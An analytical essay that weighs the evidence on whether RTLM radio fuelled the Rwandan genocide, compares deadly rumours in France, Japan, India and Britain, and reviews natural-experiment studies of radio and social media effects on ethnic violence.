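In *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, Danning (2018) objects that Yanagizawa-Drott measured whether a village could receive RTLM, not whether its residents listened to it. Studies in Zambia and Kenya found that people carried radios to work in the fields and listened together in bars and markets. If Rwandans did the same, people from a valley with poor reception might have heard RTLM while working on a hillside.

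He repeats a story from Li about a militia member who spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio to his ear, then climbed down to tell people what he had heard. Presumably the reception was poor at street level, so a map of radio coverage could have left out both the militia member and the people he told.

Danning also tested whether RTLM coverage helped predict violence. He fitted Yanagizawa-Drott's model to some of the villages and used it to predict which of two other villages would have more participants. The model was right 64.4% of the time with RTLM coverage included and 64.5% without it. For militia violence, both figures were 63.7%. For individual violence, they were 64.1% with coverage and 63.5% without. None of the differences was statistically significant.

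Both objections are weaker than they seem. Suppose that RTLM reaches 60% of one village and 10% of another, but residents of the second village often listen elsewhere, so 60% of people in the first village and 40% in the second hear it. The villages differ by 50 points in coverage but only 20 points in listening. If the first village is more violent because of RTLM, listening must have had a stronger effect than the coverage figures imply. Random errors of this kind would usually lead Yanagizawa-Drott to underestimate the effect rather than find one that doesn't exist.

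The prediction test is also a poor way to detect a small effect. Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate for total violence is about twice its standard error. In a sample of this size, a variable with that ratio typically explains about half a percent of the variation that the other variables leave unexplained, so adding it would barely improve the predictions even if the effect were real.

Danning's better argument is that the errors may not be random. The government had encouraged rural families to move to hillsides or valley bottoms, and terrain could have influenced both where they settled and how well the software predicted their reception. If terrain also affected violence in ways that Yanagizawa-Drott didn't measure, his estimate could be too high or too low. People living near a covered village may also have heard RTLM for themselves when they travelled, which could explain part of the spillover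 but not why it appeared only for militia violence.

Danning wrote the article as part of his job at the Foundation for Individual Rights in Education (FIRE), a free speech organisation, and a grant from the John Templeton Foundation funded his position there. FIRE announced the article under the headline *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*. Danning is more cautious in the article, where he accepts that RTLM probably contributed to specific killings. He also published his data so that others could check his results.

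He also cites a study by Hollie Nyseth Brehm that compared whole communes and found no significant association between RTLM coverage and the level of killing. This is weaker evidence against Yanagizawa-Drott than it seems, because it relies on differences between communes, which Yanagizawa-Drott tried to remove. Coverage was better in the north, where there were fewer Tutsi and the RPF arrived sooner, and both factors could hide an effect of radio in such a comparison.

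A more recent reanalysis, *How Radio Affects Violent Conflict* (Nyseth Nzitatira, Billing and Edgerton, 2024), is harder to dismiss. It used new data on RTLM coverage and what it describes as more accurate measures of participation. It found no significant association between coverage and the number of people who took part. But violence was more likely to start immediately in areas with coverage, and the paper suggests that broadcasts helped create the critical mass needed to begin the killing.

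Their results challenge Yanagizawa-Drott on participation and Straus on timing. RTLM may still have affected participation, since a study can easily miss an effect near the bottom of the 2–18% range. By making the violence start earlier, RTLM could also have increased the death toll even if the same number of people eventually took part, because victims would have had less time to escape.

### Whether "marginal" and "10 percent" conflict

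Straus and Yanagizawa-Drott mostly agree about the size of RTLM's effect. Straus calls it marginal, meaning that most perpetrators would have joined for other reasons, and Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate implies that about 90% would have taken part without the station.

The interviews are even compatible with a slightly larger effect. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 34,000 prosecutions, or 7% of the total, to people's own exposure to RTLM. In Straus's survey, 15% of respondents said radio had led them to take part. The comparison is rough, because the survey covered only prisoners who had confessed, and some who blamed the radio might have joined anyway. But it gives no reason to think the statistical estimate is too high.

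Spillover could also explain why so few perpetrators mentioned radio. If a militia leader acted on a broadcast and then recruited ten men in the next village, all ten could truthfully say they were recruited in person. Yanagizawa-Drott quotes perpetrators interviewed by Jean Hatzfeld who remembered militia members arriving from neighbouring areas and pressuring them to take part.

The two accounts do conflict over the militias. If RTLM was responsible for 29% of militia participation, its effect there was not marginal, especially since the militias probably did most of the killing. But most of that 29% comes from the uncertain spillover estimate. Without that estimate, the militia figure falls to about 8% and the overall figure to about 7%.

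They also answer somewhat different questions. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* points out that Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate cannot disprove Straus's claim that the broadcasts mattered only in a wider context of violence. Every village he compared was in a country at war, under a government that encouraged people to kill Tutsi and take their property. Militias and soldiers killed thousands of Hutu who opposed the genocide, so refusing to take part could be dangerous. Comparing these villages can't show what the same broadcasts would have done in a peaceful country where people were free to ignore them.

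The 10% figure could be too low or too high as an estimate of RTLM's total effect. It leaves out any effect that was the same in villages with and without coverage, such as emboldening national leaders. But Yanagizawa-Drott acknowledges that if RTLM had gone off the air, other extremists might have taken its place.

There is more convincing evidence that RTLM directed some attacks around Kigali, and that violence began sooner where people could receive it, than there is for any estimate of how many people it recruited. The station broadcast to militias that already had weapons and leaders, and to people who had reason to fear what would happen if they refused to take part, so it could have both effects without persuading a peaceful population to commit genocide.

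During the genocide, Dallaire asked other countries to jam RTLM's signal. The US Department of Defense estimated that this would cost about $4 million, or roughly $80 for each of the 51,000 participants later attributed to the station. US officials decided against it, and opponents argued that jamming would violate Rwanda's sovereignty and freedom of speech. Jamming would have had to begin within days of Habyarimana's death to prevent much of the violence, because most of the killing was over by mid-May.

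## Rumours that ended in killing

RTLM had owners, a transmitter and government backing, so a court could ask who was responsible for its broadcasts. Often nobody knows who started a rumour. Many people who repeat it believe it, and they may change it as they pass it on.

Of the four rumours below, those in Japan and India led crowds to kill people, while those in France and Britain led mostly to riots and property damage.

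| Case | False claim | How it travelled | Who acted on it | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Fear, France, 1789 | Nobles had hired brigands to destroy the crops | Travellers, letters and alarm bells, at about 45 km a day | Villagers and local militias | Probably fewer than 20 |
| Kanto massacre, Japan, 1923 | Koreans were setting fires, poisoning wells and preparing to attack | Refugees, police, soldiers and newspapers, across the region within about two days | Vigilantes, soldiers and police | Estimates run from several hundred to more than 6,000 |
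| Lynchings in India, 2017–2018 | Strangers were kidnapping children | WhatsApp messages and conversation | Local crowds | At least two dozen |
| Southport riots, Britain, 2024 | A Muslim asylum seeker had murdered three girls | Social media, within hours | Rioters in many towns | None in the riots |

### The Great Fear in France

In the second half of July 1789, days after Parisians stormed the Bastille, peasants across much of France heard a false rumour that nobles had hired brigands to cut the unripe corn. They had some reason to be afraid, because the harvest of 1788 had been bad, hungry bands were roaming the countryside, and some nobles wanted to disband the new National Assembly. Villagers armed themselves, and when no brigands came, some attacked the local lord's castle or made him sign away his rights.

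*The Two Great Fears of 1789* (Elster, 2010) cites a count in which 53% of actions against lords damaged property and only 3% involved violence against the lords themselves. We can therefore learn more from this case about how a rumour spreads than about how it leads to killing.

Zapperi, Varlet-Bertrand and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology models explain rumour spreading during France’s Great Fear of 1789*, treated the rumour as a disease that towns could catch. They took the dates and places of the panic from the historian Georges Lefebvre, who had collected letters and other records almost a century earlier, and matched them to a map of eighteenth-century roads. In their model, a town is susceptible before the panic reaches it, infected while the panic lasts and recovered afterwards. Some towns panicked more than once, so a recovered town can become infected again.

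In the standard form of such a model, infected towns pass the rumour on at a rate *β* and recover at a rate *γ*. The ratio *R*₀ = *β*/*γ* is the average number of towns that one infected town would reach if no other town had heard the rumour. Techno-Science puts it at 1.5 for the Great Fear. Once a third of the towns that could catch the rumour have had it, each infected town reaches only 1.5 × ⅔ = 1 town on average, and the outbreak begins to shrink. This calculation ignores geography and repeat infections, but it shows why a rumour can fade without anyone refuting it.

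The panic started separately in several places, including Clisson in the west on 20 July and Vesoul in the east on 22 July, according to ZME Science. It peaked on 30 July and was over by 6 August. Nature Asia's bilingual press release *フランス革命期の「大恐怖」における噂の拡散を可視化* (2025) gives the average speed at which the rumours spread as 45 km a day in English and 45 km an hour in Japanese. The Japanese figure must be a mistake, since no horse could keep up that pace.

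News from Paris reached Lyon in two days, roughly 200 km a day, so the rumour moved far more slowly than the fastest post. People may have carried it mostly on foot, or taken time in each town to decide whether to believe it. About 40% of the affected places were near a post station, but this doesn't show that letters spread the rumour, because the stations stood on the main roads, where travellers would also have brought it.

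Zapperi and colleagues concluded that the people involved acted rationally. The panic was more likely to reach towns that were populous, literate and relatively rich, which doesn't fit the picture of isolated, ignorant peasants. It was also more likely where wheat was expensive. But ZME Science reports no significant link with recent jumps in the price, so sudden hunger doesn't seem to explain where the panic spread.

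The study's best evidence comes from land law. Parent and Bastidon (2025), two of the study's authors, explain in *Epidémiologie de la Grande Peur* that in much of southern and eastern France, a lord who could not produce his title lost his rights over the land. Peasants there could free themselves from his dues by burning his papers, and most of the attacks on lords and castles happened in these regions. In much of the centre and west, peasants had to prove their own title, so a signed renunciation from the lord was more useful to them than burning his papers. In Brittany, destroying the papers would not have removed the lord's rights.

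Elster gives emotion a larger role. He thinks the belief in brigands hired at short notice to cut unripe corn "verges on the hallucinatory", and he describes several ways the panic reinforced itself. Villages rang the tocsin, an alarm bell that neighbouring villages could hear. Like the public messages Chwe describes, it let everyone know that everyone else had heard the warning. Refugees exaggerated the danger so that nobody would call them cowards for running away. Sceptics had reason to keep quiet because their neighbours might suspect them of helping the plotters. Villagers could therefore act on a rumour that many of them privately doubted.

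The land-law finding is good evidence that the people who burned papers knew what they would gain, but much weaker evidence of why they had believed in the brigands. People can take up arms in a panic, find no enemy, and then make sensible use of the armed crowd. Elster thinks the motives were partly calculated, so he is closer to Parent and Bastidon than they suggest. The finding about literacy is also open to doubt, because people in literate towns probably wrote more of the letters that Lefebvre found.

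In the epidemic model, the panic ended because fewer and fewer towns were left to infect. This explanation is simpler than Parent and Bastidon's argument that the panic ended because it had achieved its purpose. The National Assembly abolished feudal privileges on the night of 4 August, and the rumour faded two days later, but the panic had been declining since 30 July, and news from Paris took four days to reach Marseille.

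Many deputies in the Assembly owned land, and reports of violence in the provinces reached them in two waves, around 28 July and 2 August. They first considered a motion insisting that people keep paying taxes and feudal dues, then chose concessions. A false rumour had led to real attacks, and the deputies' response to those attacks helped to end feudalism in France.

### Koreans after the Kanto earthquake

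An earthquake struck Tokyo and Yokohama just before noon on 1 September 1923. The earthquake and the fires that followed killed more than 100,000 people. Later that day, people in Tokyo said that socialists and Koreans had started the fires. Others heard that Koreans had poisoned the wells, or that 3,000 of them were on their way to attack, according to Unseen Japan's *Kanto Massacre*. Japan had ruled Korea since 1910, and its newspapers had been printing sensational stories about Korean plots for years.

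The earthquake damaged the telephone and telegraph networks and disrupted the newspapers, and Japan had no regular radio broadcasts yet. Nakamori points out in *Information and Rumors in the Great Kanto Earthquake disaster* that some channels still worked, including the wireless station at Funabashi, ships in Yokohama harbour and some police and railway lines. At Funabashi, a naval officer who had received official and unofficial reports of Korean riots sent out desperate calls for reinforcements against troops that did not exist. Working equipment could spread the rumour as easily as correct it, so radio might not have prevented the panic, although people have often suggested that it would have.

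Lynchings began before officials sent orders to guard against Korean attacks. *The 8 p.m. Battle Cry* (2022), a study of the rumours in central Tokyo, describes a newspaper's car announcing by loudspeaker at about 2.30 p.m. on 1 September that a riot had broken out in another district. That evening, vigilantes in Kojimachi, next to the Imperial Palace, were lynching people they suspected of being Korean. Officials sent the orders through police and military channels on 2 September. From that night, residents formed vigilante groups in almost every neighbourhood that had survived the fires.

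The Home Ministry sent a telegram to the prefectural governors on the morning of 3 September, according to Japan Press Weekly (2017). Zoom Japan's *The dark side of the earthquake* (2023) quotes a ministry message to police stations, also received by newspapers, warning that Koreans were "plotting violent crimes and riots". More of the attacks on Koreans that led to prosecutions took place on 3 September than on any other day. The lynchings had begun two days earlier, so the telegram can't have started them, and some would probably have happened without any official warning. But the warnings reached places the earthquake had barely affected, and they showed people that the government believed the rumour.

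People fleeing Tokyo also brought the story of poisoned wells with them, and a Tokyo newspaper then printed it, according to Shinoda and Arai's *Record of the 1923 Kanto Earthquake in the Northwest of Saitama Prefecture*. A resident of Saitama could therefore hear the same claim from a refugee, a policeman and a newspaper, and mistake it for three separate reports. American analysts later made a similar mistake with Curveball's claims.

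Historians have long disagreed about whether officials invented the rumours or picked them up from the public, but both sides agree that officials played a central part in spreading them. *The 8 p.m. Battle Cry* goes further and argues that the police deliberately turned people against Koreans to prevent riots against the state. Its best evidence is that the head of the Tokyo police later praised the "highly effective" work of his "propaganda forces" and said that almost all the riots officials feared most had been prevented.

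The police also said their propaganda was meant to stop rumours and calm the public, so the word "propaganda" doesn't prove they set out to cause killings. The officer at Funabashi seems to have been truly frightened. Some officials may have used the rumour while others believed it, and a few may have done both.

The vigilantes questioned passers-by and attacked people whose appearance, manner or speech made them seem Korean. Soldiers also killed Koreans. *殺傷事件の発生* ("The Outbreak of Killings"), a chapter of a Japanese government report on the disaster, says that seeing soldiers use force against Koreans must have convinced onlookers that the rumours were true. Seeing this would have persuaded them more than any written warning could.

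The killing continued for a time after the official message changed. When police tried to protect Koreans by taking them into custody, crowds attacked the convoys and police stations. In Saitama and Gunma, crowds killed about 81 people in such attacks between 4 and 6 September, and in Chiba they killed 54 whom escorts were taking to the authorities. These attacks account for more than half of the 233 Koreans whose deaths led to prosecutions. They are probably overrepresented among the prosecutions, because prosecutors had agreed to concentrate on the most conspicuous cases and on people who had defied the police. The attacks still show that police often could not persuade crowds to reject a rumour that other officers had helped to spread.

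Those prosecutions also covered the deaths of 58 Japanese and three Chinese people, nearly all of whom the killers had mistaken for Koreans. Adding the deaths that soldiers and police recorded brings the official total to about 578, which is certainly too low. Japan's colonial government in Korea privately estimated that about 813 Koreans had been killed. Korean investigators, working without official help, first counted about 2,600. Their final count, which a Korean newspaper in Shanghai published that December, was 6,661.

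The Cabinet Office of Japan's *殺傷事件の検証*, from the same government report, explains that historians treat the highest figure with caution because it includes 2,256 late additions with no location more precise than a prefecture. The historian Yamada Shoji says nobody can now establish where these additions came from. The official figures have a worse problem, because in November the prime minister and four other ministers decided to conceal completely the killing of at least 200 people in the Oshima district of Tokyo. A crowd, police and soldiers had taken part in the killings on 3 September. The army recorded the victims as Koreans, but the police told the Foreign Ministry that about 300 Chinese workers had died.

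Japan's Justice Ministry looked for the crimes that the rumours blamed on Koreans and found no evidence of an organised plot. It listed two murders and three assaults, but could not identify a suspect in any of them.

During riots over the price of rice in 1918, officials had similarly blamed agitators from the burakumin, a hereditary outcast group, and tried to mobilise local firefighters and army reservists against them, with little success. The 1923 rumours may have had much more effect because they offered an explanation for the fires and reached people who had lost their homes and could not find out what was happening.

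### Kidnapping rumours in India

In 2017 and 2018, WhatsApp messages warned Indian parents that gangs were kidnapping children. Crowds then killed people they took for kidnappers. Many of the victims were strangers passing through. The Pulitzer Center (2018) described a case in which a mob kicked in an office door and beat five men to death.

One of the most widely shared videos seemed to show men on a motorcycle snatching a child from a street. It came from a child-safety film made in Karachi, Pakistan. In the full version, the men bring the child back and hold up a warning to parents, but someone had cut the ending. The messages sent with the video said that kidnappings like this were happening nearby. Without those messages, the video would have alarmed viewers but given them no reason to suspect the stranger in front of them.

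In July 2018, WhatsApp began limiting Indian users to forwarding a message to five chats at once. A group could then have 256 members, so one person could still reach about 1,275 others in a single step. But a limit can work without blocking every message. If each recipient would otherwise pass a rumour to 1.5 new people on average, stopping just over a third of those forwards would eventually end its spread.

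According to HuffPost India, software costing 1,000 rupees, or about $14, could get round the restrictions, and companies sold mass messaging as a service. These workarounds weakened the limits on organised propaganda more than on frightened parents, who were unlikely to buy software to warn their neighbours. Police also could not trace a rumour to the person who started it, because WhatsApp encrypts its messages.

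The killings led to calls to teach people how to recognise false messages, but Banaji and Bhat argue in *WhatsApp Vigilantes* that the main cause was prejudice rather than a lack of technical skill. They and their colleagues held focus groups and interviews in four Indian states between November 2018 and August 2019 to study how people received and passed on such messages, according to *Deciphering Viral Trends in WhatsApp* (2024). They concluded that people trusted and shared a false story about a group they despised, whatever its source, because it fitted what they already believed.

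Interviews are a good way to learn how people justify sharing a message, but they can't show how many killings the messages caused. Prejudice also explains belief in some rumours better than in others. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, notes that rumours about cow slaughter and cattle theft have also gathered mobs. Those rumours usually target Muslims or low-caste Hindus, and prejudice is an obvious reason to believe them. Many victims of the kidnapping rumours were simply outsiders. Suspicion of strangers is also a kind of prejudice, but it doesn't require hatred of a particular religion or caste.

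Prejudice alone cannot explain the timing either, since it was much older than the killings. The new factor may have been WhatsApp, which let a warning reach most of a district from people its readers knew. Bhat's *The intricate design of mediated mob violence* seems right to caution against explaining such violence by technology alone, while still treating the technology as important. WhatsApp paid for the research, and an emphasis on prejudice might appear to suit the company, but Banaji and Bhat also recommended changes to the platform.

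### The Southport riots

On 29 July 2024, a 17-year-old stabbed three young girls to death at a dance class in Southport, in northern England. Within hours, social media posts named the attacker as "Ali Al-Shakati" and described him as an asylum seeker who had recently arrived by boat. The name was false, and the attacker had been born in Cardiff to Rwandan parents.

A crowd attacked Southport's mosque the following evening. Riots then spread to many other towns, though nobody died in them. BBC News' *MPs reject two-tier policing claims in 2024 riots* reports that rioters attacked mosques and hotels housing asylum seekers. About Manchester reports that police made more than 1,500 arrests and needed an estimated 40,000 extra officer shifts in ten days.

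In *Police response to the 2024 summer disorder* (2025), MPs on the Home Affairs Committee partly blamed the law on contempt of court, which restricts what officials can say about a suspect before a trial. According to The Independent (2025), the committee found that these limits "created an information vacuum that allowed disinformation to flourish".

This agrees with one of two accounts of rumour described in *災害流言の展開とその特性*, Nakamori's article on rumours in disasters. The psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman thought that people distort a story as they retell it, each changing it to fit their own assumptions. The sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani thought that people produce rumours together when they want more information than they can get. If Shibutani is right, an early and accurate statement should leave less room for a false one.

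The dates suggest it would have helped only partly. Police said on 30 July that the name was wrong, and a judge allowed the media to publish the real one on 1 August. The worst of the rioting came that weekend, two or three days later, when anyone could look up the attacker's name. Some rioters may not have seen or believed the correction. Others were probably angry about immigration in general, and for them the attacker's Rwandan parents may have mattered more than his place of birth. The false name plausibly explains why the first crowd chose a mosque, but it explains much less about the later riots.

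Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, concluded in October 2024 that there was a clear connection between online activity and the violence. That connection could include posts that persuaded people, told them where to meet, or merely celebrated what had already happened. HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, found in *Police ill-equipped to tackle impact of online content during serious disorder* that forces needed to be better prepared for the risks of online content and to give more priority to intelligence about disorder.

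According to BBC News, the committee also found that several forces were unprepared for the level of violence, although it called the overall response "entirely appropriate". Better monitoring might have given them more warning, but even police who read every hostile post would have to predict which ones would bring a crowd onto the streets, and Granovetter's model suggests that wording alone is a poor guide.

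### What rumours add to hostility

In *The Deadly Ethnic Riot* (2001), the political scientist Donald Horowitz examined 150 episodes of ethnic violence in some 50 countries. He found that rumours are crucial in triggering riots and that deliberate organisation plays a surprisingly limited part. Riots tend to happen in periods of political uncertainty, and rioters show little remorse afterwards.

The limited role of organisation seems to contradict Anderson, who held that the state is always behind mass murder within a country. Both views may be right, because they concern violence on different scales. A crowd can kill dozens of people in an afternoon without orders, as crowds in India did. Killing hundreds of thousands takes months and usually needs transport, weapons and the consent of the authorities. The Kanto massacre falls between the two. Local crowds began it, then the government backed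 their rumour and soldiers joined in.

Horowitz also noticed that the rumours often accuse the victims of what the crowd is about to do to them. People in Sri Lanka heard that a Tamil army was marching south, and people in northern Nigeria heard that an Ibo army was coming north, though neither army existed. Some people in Tokyo in 1923 heard that Koreans were massacring Japanese women and children. Such a story lets attackers think of themselves as defenders, which may help explain why they feel so little remorse. It also gives people who are not especially hostile a reason to join in.

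That would make a rumour more than a pretext, but it is hard to tell afterwards whether the attackers believed it. Someone who wanted to attack his neighbours anyway has good reason to claim that he did. People's behaviour at the time is better evidence. The Tokyo residents who sat upstairs in the dark and shouted to keep imaginary attackers away were probably sincere, while a looter who took the chance to rob his neighbours may not have been.

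Rumours also help to explain why violence breaks out when it does. Hostility can last for decades, while most of the killing after the Kanto earthquake took less than a week. But a shocking event usually comes first, and the earthquake in Japan or the triple murder in Britain could have led to some violence without a false story. In both countries, people learned from the rumour whom to blame. Without it, they might have been just as angry but attacked someone else, or been less violent because their anger had no obvious target.

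*Rumor dynamics in ethnic violence* (Bhavnani, Findley and Kuklinski, 2009) used a computer simulation to study rumours that promote violence. It found that such rumours are not inevitable and can spread without leaders, but survive best when leaders hold extreme beliefs. A simulation shows only what follows from its assumptions, but the result fits the historical cases. The French panic spread from town to town with no leader directing it. In 1923, vigilantes began killing before the ministry sent its telegram, and the killing largely ended around 5 September, when the government was suppressing the story it had helped to spread.

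All four rumours were short, simple claims that almost anyone could have made up. Their power came from the people who repeated them, such as a neighbour, a policeman or a relative in a family WhatsApp group. An AI that wrote better rumours would therefore add little to the danger, unless it could also make them seem to come from people whom readers trusted.

According to the U.S. Institute of Peace, Horowitz's evidence also includes some 50 control cases, places where riots might have occurred but did not. This is an advantage over studies that look only at massacres. But because Horowitz compares places rather than rumours, his evidence can't establish how dangerous a rumour is. If 90 of 100 riots followed a rumour, it could be that nearly every rumour of this kind ends in a riot, or that 10,000 others led to no violence.

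## Natural experiments on radio and social media elsewhere

Natural experiments like Yanagizawa-Drott's can isolate the effect of a particular message, which Horowitz's comparison of places can't. Researchers have used accidents that affected who received a message, such as hills that block a radio signal, internet failures and the home towns of a website founder's classmates. Most of these studies measured votes, attitudes or attacks on individuals, because massacres are too rare to compare in this way.

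### Friendly and unfriendly audiences

In Germany, control of the radio changed hands while the transmitters stayed in place. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared areas with stronger and weaker reception. While the elected governments of the Weimar Republic controlled political news on the radio, Nazi support grew more slowly in areas with stronger reception. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, the stations campaigned for him, and radio helped the Nazis in the March election.

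Geography alone can't easily explain this reversal, since the terrain had not changed. But in the same weeks the Nazis also gained control of the police and used them against their opponents. If they intimidated voters more in towns with good reception, some of the apparent effect of radio would be due to that intimidation.

Once the dictatorship was in place, radio propaganda led to more antisemitic acts and more denunciations of Jews by ordinary citizens. It worked best in places with a long history of antisemitism. Where antisemitism had historically been low, the broadcasts reduced support for the Nazi message.

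The effect of social media in Russia also depended on what people already believed. Pavel Durov launched VKontakte (VK), a Russian network much like Facebook, in October 2006, while he was a student at Saint Petersburg State University. Most of the first users were his fellow students, who then brought in friends and relatives at home. Cities that happened to send more students to the university in Durov's years therefore tended to have more VK users long afterwards. In *Social Media and Xenophobia*, Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues (2019) used this chance variation to estimate VK's effect on hate crime between 2007 and 2015. They adjusted for the number of students each city had sent several years earlier and later, in case some cities had closer ties to the university.

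In cities where Rodina, an openly xenophobic party, had done best in the 2003 election, 10% more VK users meant about 22% more hate crime victims. VK had no clear effect in cities where Rodina had done worst. It also had no consistent effect on average across all cities, although those estimates were too imprecise to rule out a large one.

VK seems to have both changed minds and helped people act together. The effect was stronger for crimes with several attackers, which suggests coordination, but ethnic crimes by lone attackers also rose. To find out what people privately believed, Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 people in 124 cities. They gave each person a list of statements and asked only how many they agreed with. Some of the lists, chosen at random, included an extra statement about disliking certain ethnicities. The difference in average counts between the two groups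 showed what share of people agreed with the extra statement, without exposing any individual's answer. By this measure, a 10% increase in VK users raised the share who agreed by 9.5%. The researchers found no such increase when they asked people directly.

The main doubt is whether VK caused more hate crimes or only made them more visible. The figures come from SOVA, a Russian organisation that collects reports of hate crime, which is more likely to learn of an attack if people discuss it online. If that explained the result, the effect should have been larger in small cities with few newspapers and should have grown as VK did. Bursztyn and colleagues found neither pattern. They also found no sign of the effect in 2004–2006, before VK could have had any influence, but the records for those years are incomplete.

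Existing hostility doesn't always make a message more powerful. *Cross-border Media and Nationalism* (DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2012) studied Croatian villages that could pick up Serbian public radio more than a decade after the war between Croats and Serbs. The station broadcast for listeners in Serbia, and many Croats tuned in for entertainment (Della Vigna, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2014, the published version). In villages with reception, extreme Croatian nationalist parties won 2.3 percentage points more of the vote, compared with an average of about 7%. Those villages were also 35 to 40 percentage points more likely to have graffiti insulting Serbs, some of which called for killing them.

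Here the effect on votes tended to be smaller in villages that had played an important part in the war. DellaVigna and colleagues suggest that vivid memories had already made people there nationalistic, so the radio changed their views less. This is compatible with the Russian result. Propaganda can't easily win a party the vote of someone who already hates his neighbours and supports that party, but he may still be waiting for companions or an occasion to attack.

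The Croats were also reacting against what they heard. In an experiment, 80 Croatian students listened to about 15 minutes of news and songs. Those whose recording included Serbian public radio felt more hostile to Serbs afterwards than those who heard only Croatian stations, but no more hostile to Bosnians or Hungarians. A more neutral Serbian station had a weaker effect. A text can therefore provoke hatred in the people it insults, even if its author was addressing someone else.

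Only 16 of the 139 villages had reception, a small number to base the result on. The researchers tested reception with a portable radio, but in a street survey, 56% of people in villages classed as having no signal said they could get Serbian radio. As with the Rwandans who listened away from home, such misclassification would tend to hide an effect rather than create one. The researchers estimate that the radio changed the votes of about 3–4% of the listeners it could have won over.

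### Facebook failures and attacks on refugees

Around a million refugees arrived in Germany in 2015 and 2016. Between January 2015 and early 2017, campaign groups recorded 3,335 incidents directed at them. About two thirds were damage to property, but there were also 534 assaults and 225 cases of arson. Müller and Schwarz (2019) asked in *Fanning the Flames of Hate* whether Facebook contributed to these attacks.

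They counted how often the word for "refugee" appeared each week in posts on the national Facebook page of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a party opposed to immigration. They then compared 4,466 municipalities by how many residents used the page. Attacks rose everywhere in weeks with more posts about refugees, but they rose more where more people used the page. From a low week to a high one, the increase in a city with many users exceeded the increase in a city with a typical number by about 35% of the average rate of attacks.

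The AfD's share of the vote did not predict the same pattern once Müller and Schwarz took Facebook use into account. This is evidence against the possibility that AfD supporters are simply more likely to attack refugees when refugees are in the news. Müller and Schwarz got similar results when they measured Facebook use by the number of people on a page about Nutella, the chocolate spread, whose fans have no obvious politics. Posts about the European Union did not predict attacks on refugees. The link between posts about refugees and attacks on them also weakened in weeks when football or Donald Trump's election dominated the news.

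They base their claim that Facebook was a cause on outages. In weeks with major Facebook outages, posts about refugees no longer predicted more attacks in places with many users. The same was true during local internet outages, when there were about 70% fewer attacks.

The 70% figure is less certain than it looks. The study identified 313 municipality-weeks (one municipality in one week) with a severe internet failure. On average, there was one anti-refugee incident for every 149 municipality-weeks, so 313 would contain about two incidents even if the internet had worked perfectly. By chance alone, there would be one or none more than a third of the time. This is only a rough check, because Müller and Schwarz measured incidents relative to the number of refugees in each place. They also report similar results from a broader measure covering more than 1,200 municipality-weeks, but even those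 would normally contain only about eight incidents. It is also surprising that Facebook failures appear to have cancelled the whole effect, because they usually lasted hours and the study counted incidents by the week.

Euronews (2018) reported public criticism of the data in an early draft. Bursztyn and colleagues raise a more basic objection that posts might change only the date of an attack. A man who was going to set fire to a refugee home anyway might do so in a week when his feed was full of posts about refugees. Weekly figures would then show a strong link with Facebook even if the total number of fires that year stayed the same. The VK study avoids this problem by adding up hate crimes over nine years.

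Müller and Schwarz argue that social media spreads hostility that has other sources, and that exposure may push some potential attackers to act. They don't claim that it creates attacks "out of thin air". *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2020), a later version of the paper, adds that right-wing posts used narrower and more loaded language than news reports did.

A related American study by the same two economists linked Twitter use to hate crimes against Muslims. Akhtar, Hoang-Lee and colleagues (2025) repeated its calculations in *A comment on "From Hashtag to Hate Crime"* and confirmed the main result, a 32% rise in hate crimes for a typical difference in Twitter use between places. This makes a computing error unlikely but can't settle whether Twitter was the cause. According to Bursztyn and colleagues, the American effect appeared only after Trump began his presidential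 campaign and came from places that already had nationalist groups.

### Broadcasts that reduced violence

The Lord's Resistance Army (LRA) is a rebel group from northern Uganda known for abducting children and forcing them to fight. In the early 2000s, Ugandan radio stations began broadcasting appeals for its members to come home. From 2008, the United Nations and aid groups helped stations in neighbouring countries do the same. On air, parents told their children they would be forgiven, former fighters said they were safe and well, and presenters explained how to surrender.

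In *The Reach of Radio*, Armand, Atwell and Gomes (2020) estimated the effects of these broadcasts. They divided the region into squares and compared how violence changed in each as stations opened, using the chance differences in reception that hills create. Some squares also happened to be within range of several stations, so they received more hours of messages. According to *Rebel radio* (2020), a summary from the American Economic Association, the broadcasts led to about 1,151 fewer deaths between 2008 and 2015 and accounted for 297 of the 2,073 people known to have left the group.

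These totals depend heavily on how the researchers calculated them. A 2018 draft by Armand and colleagues put the reduction at 2,222 to 2,586 deaths, about twice the published figure, and estimated that 520 people left the group because of the broadcasts. In the draft, a little messaging made almost no difference, while more than an hour a day cut deaths by nearly 15%. As the broadcasts drew members away, those who stayed looted more, apparently to survive.

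The researchers couldn't observe whether fighters were listening. In their survey of former fighters in the Democratic Republic of Congo, about two thirds said they had heard the appeals on the radio while they were still with the group. But the survey covered only people who had left, so it can't show how many others heard the same programmes and stayed.

Their success also depended on the amnesty Uganda had offered in 2000 and on the presence of soldiers and UN staff to whom a fighter could surrender. Many of the listeners were captives who had never wanted to join. Telling them in a broadcast that escape was possible and that their families wanted them back is much easier than talking a committed fighter out of his cause.

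After the genocide, Rwanda's new government used the state broadcaster, Radio Rwanda, to promote a shared national identity. In *Erasing Ethnicity?*, Blouin and Mukand (2019) studied 438 people in 52 villages, some of which could not receive the station because of hills. They adjusted for whether each village could receive RTLM in 1994.

One test measured how readily people sorted others into Hutu and Tutsi. Participants matched statements to pictures of men from both groups. Someone who confuses men of the same group more often than men of different groups is probably paying attention to ethnicity. People in villages with reception were 10–13 percentage points less likely to sort this way. They were also about 16 points more likely to choose a partner from the other group for a shared task. In a private game that involved trusting someone with money, they offered members of the other group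 47% more.

Critics of the Rwandan government doubt that such changes are sincere. People can go to prison for "genocide ideology", a very broadly defined offence, and the ruling party has informants in the villages, so someone who still hates the other group has good reason to hide it. To test this, Blouin and Mukand also had some participants play the trust game in public. People without radio reception offered over 25% more in public than in private, as one would expect if they were pretending. People with reception offered about the same in both.

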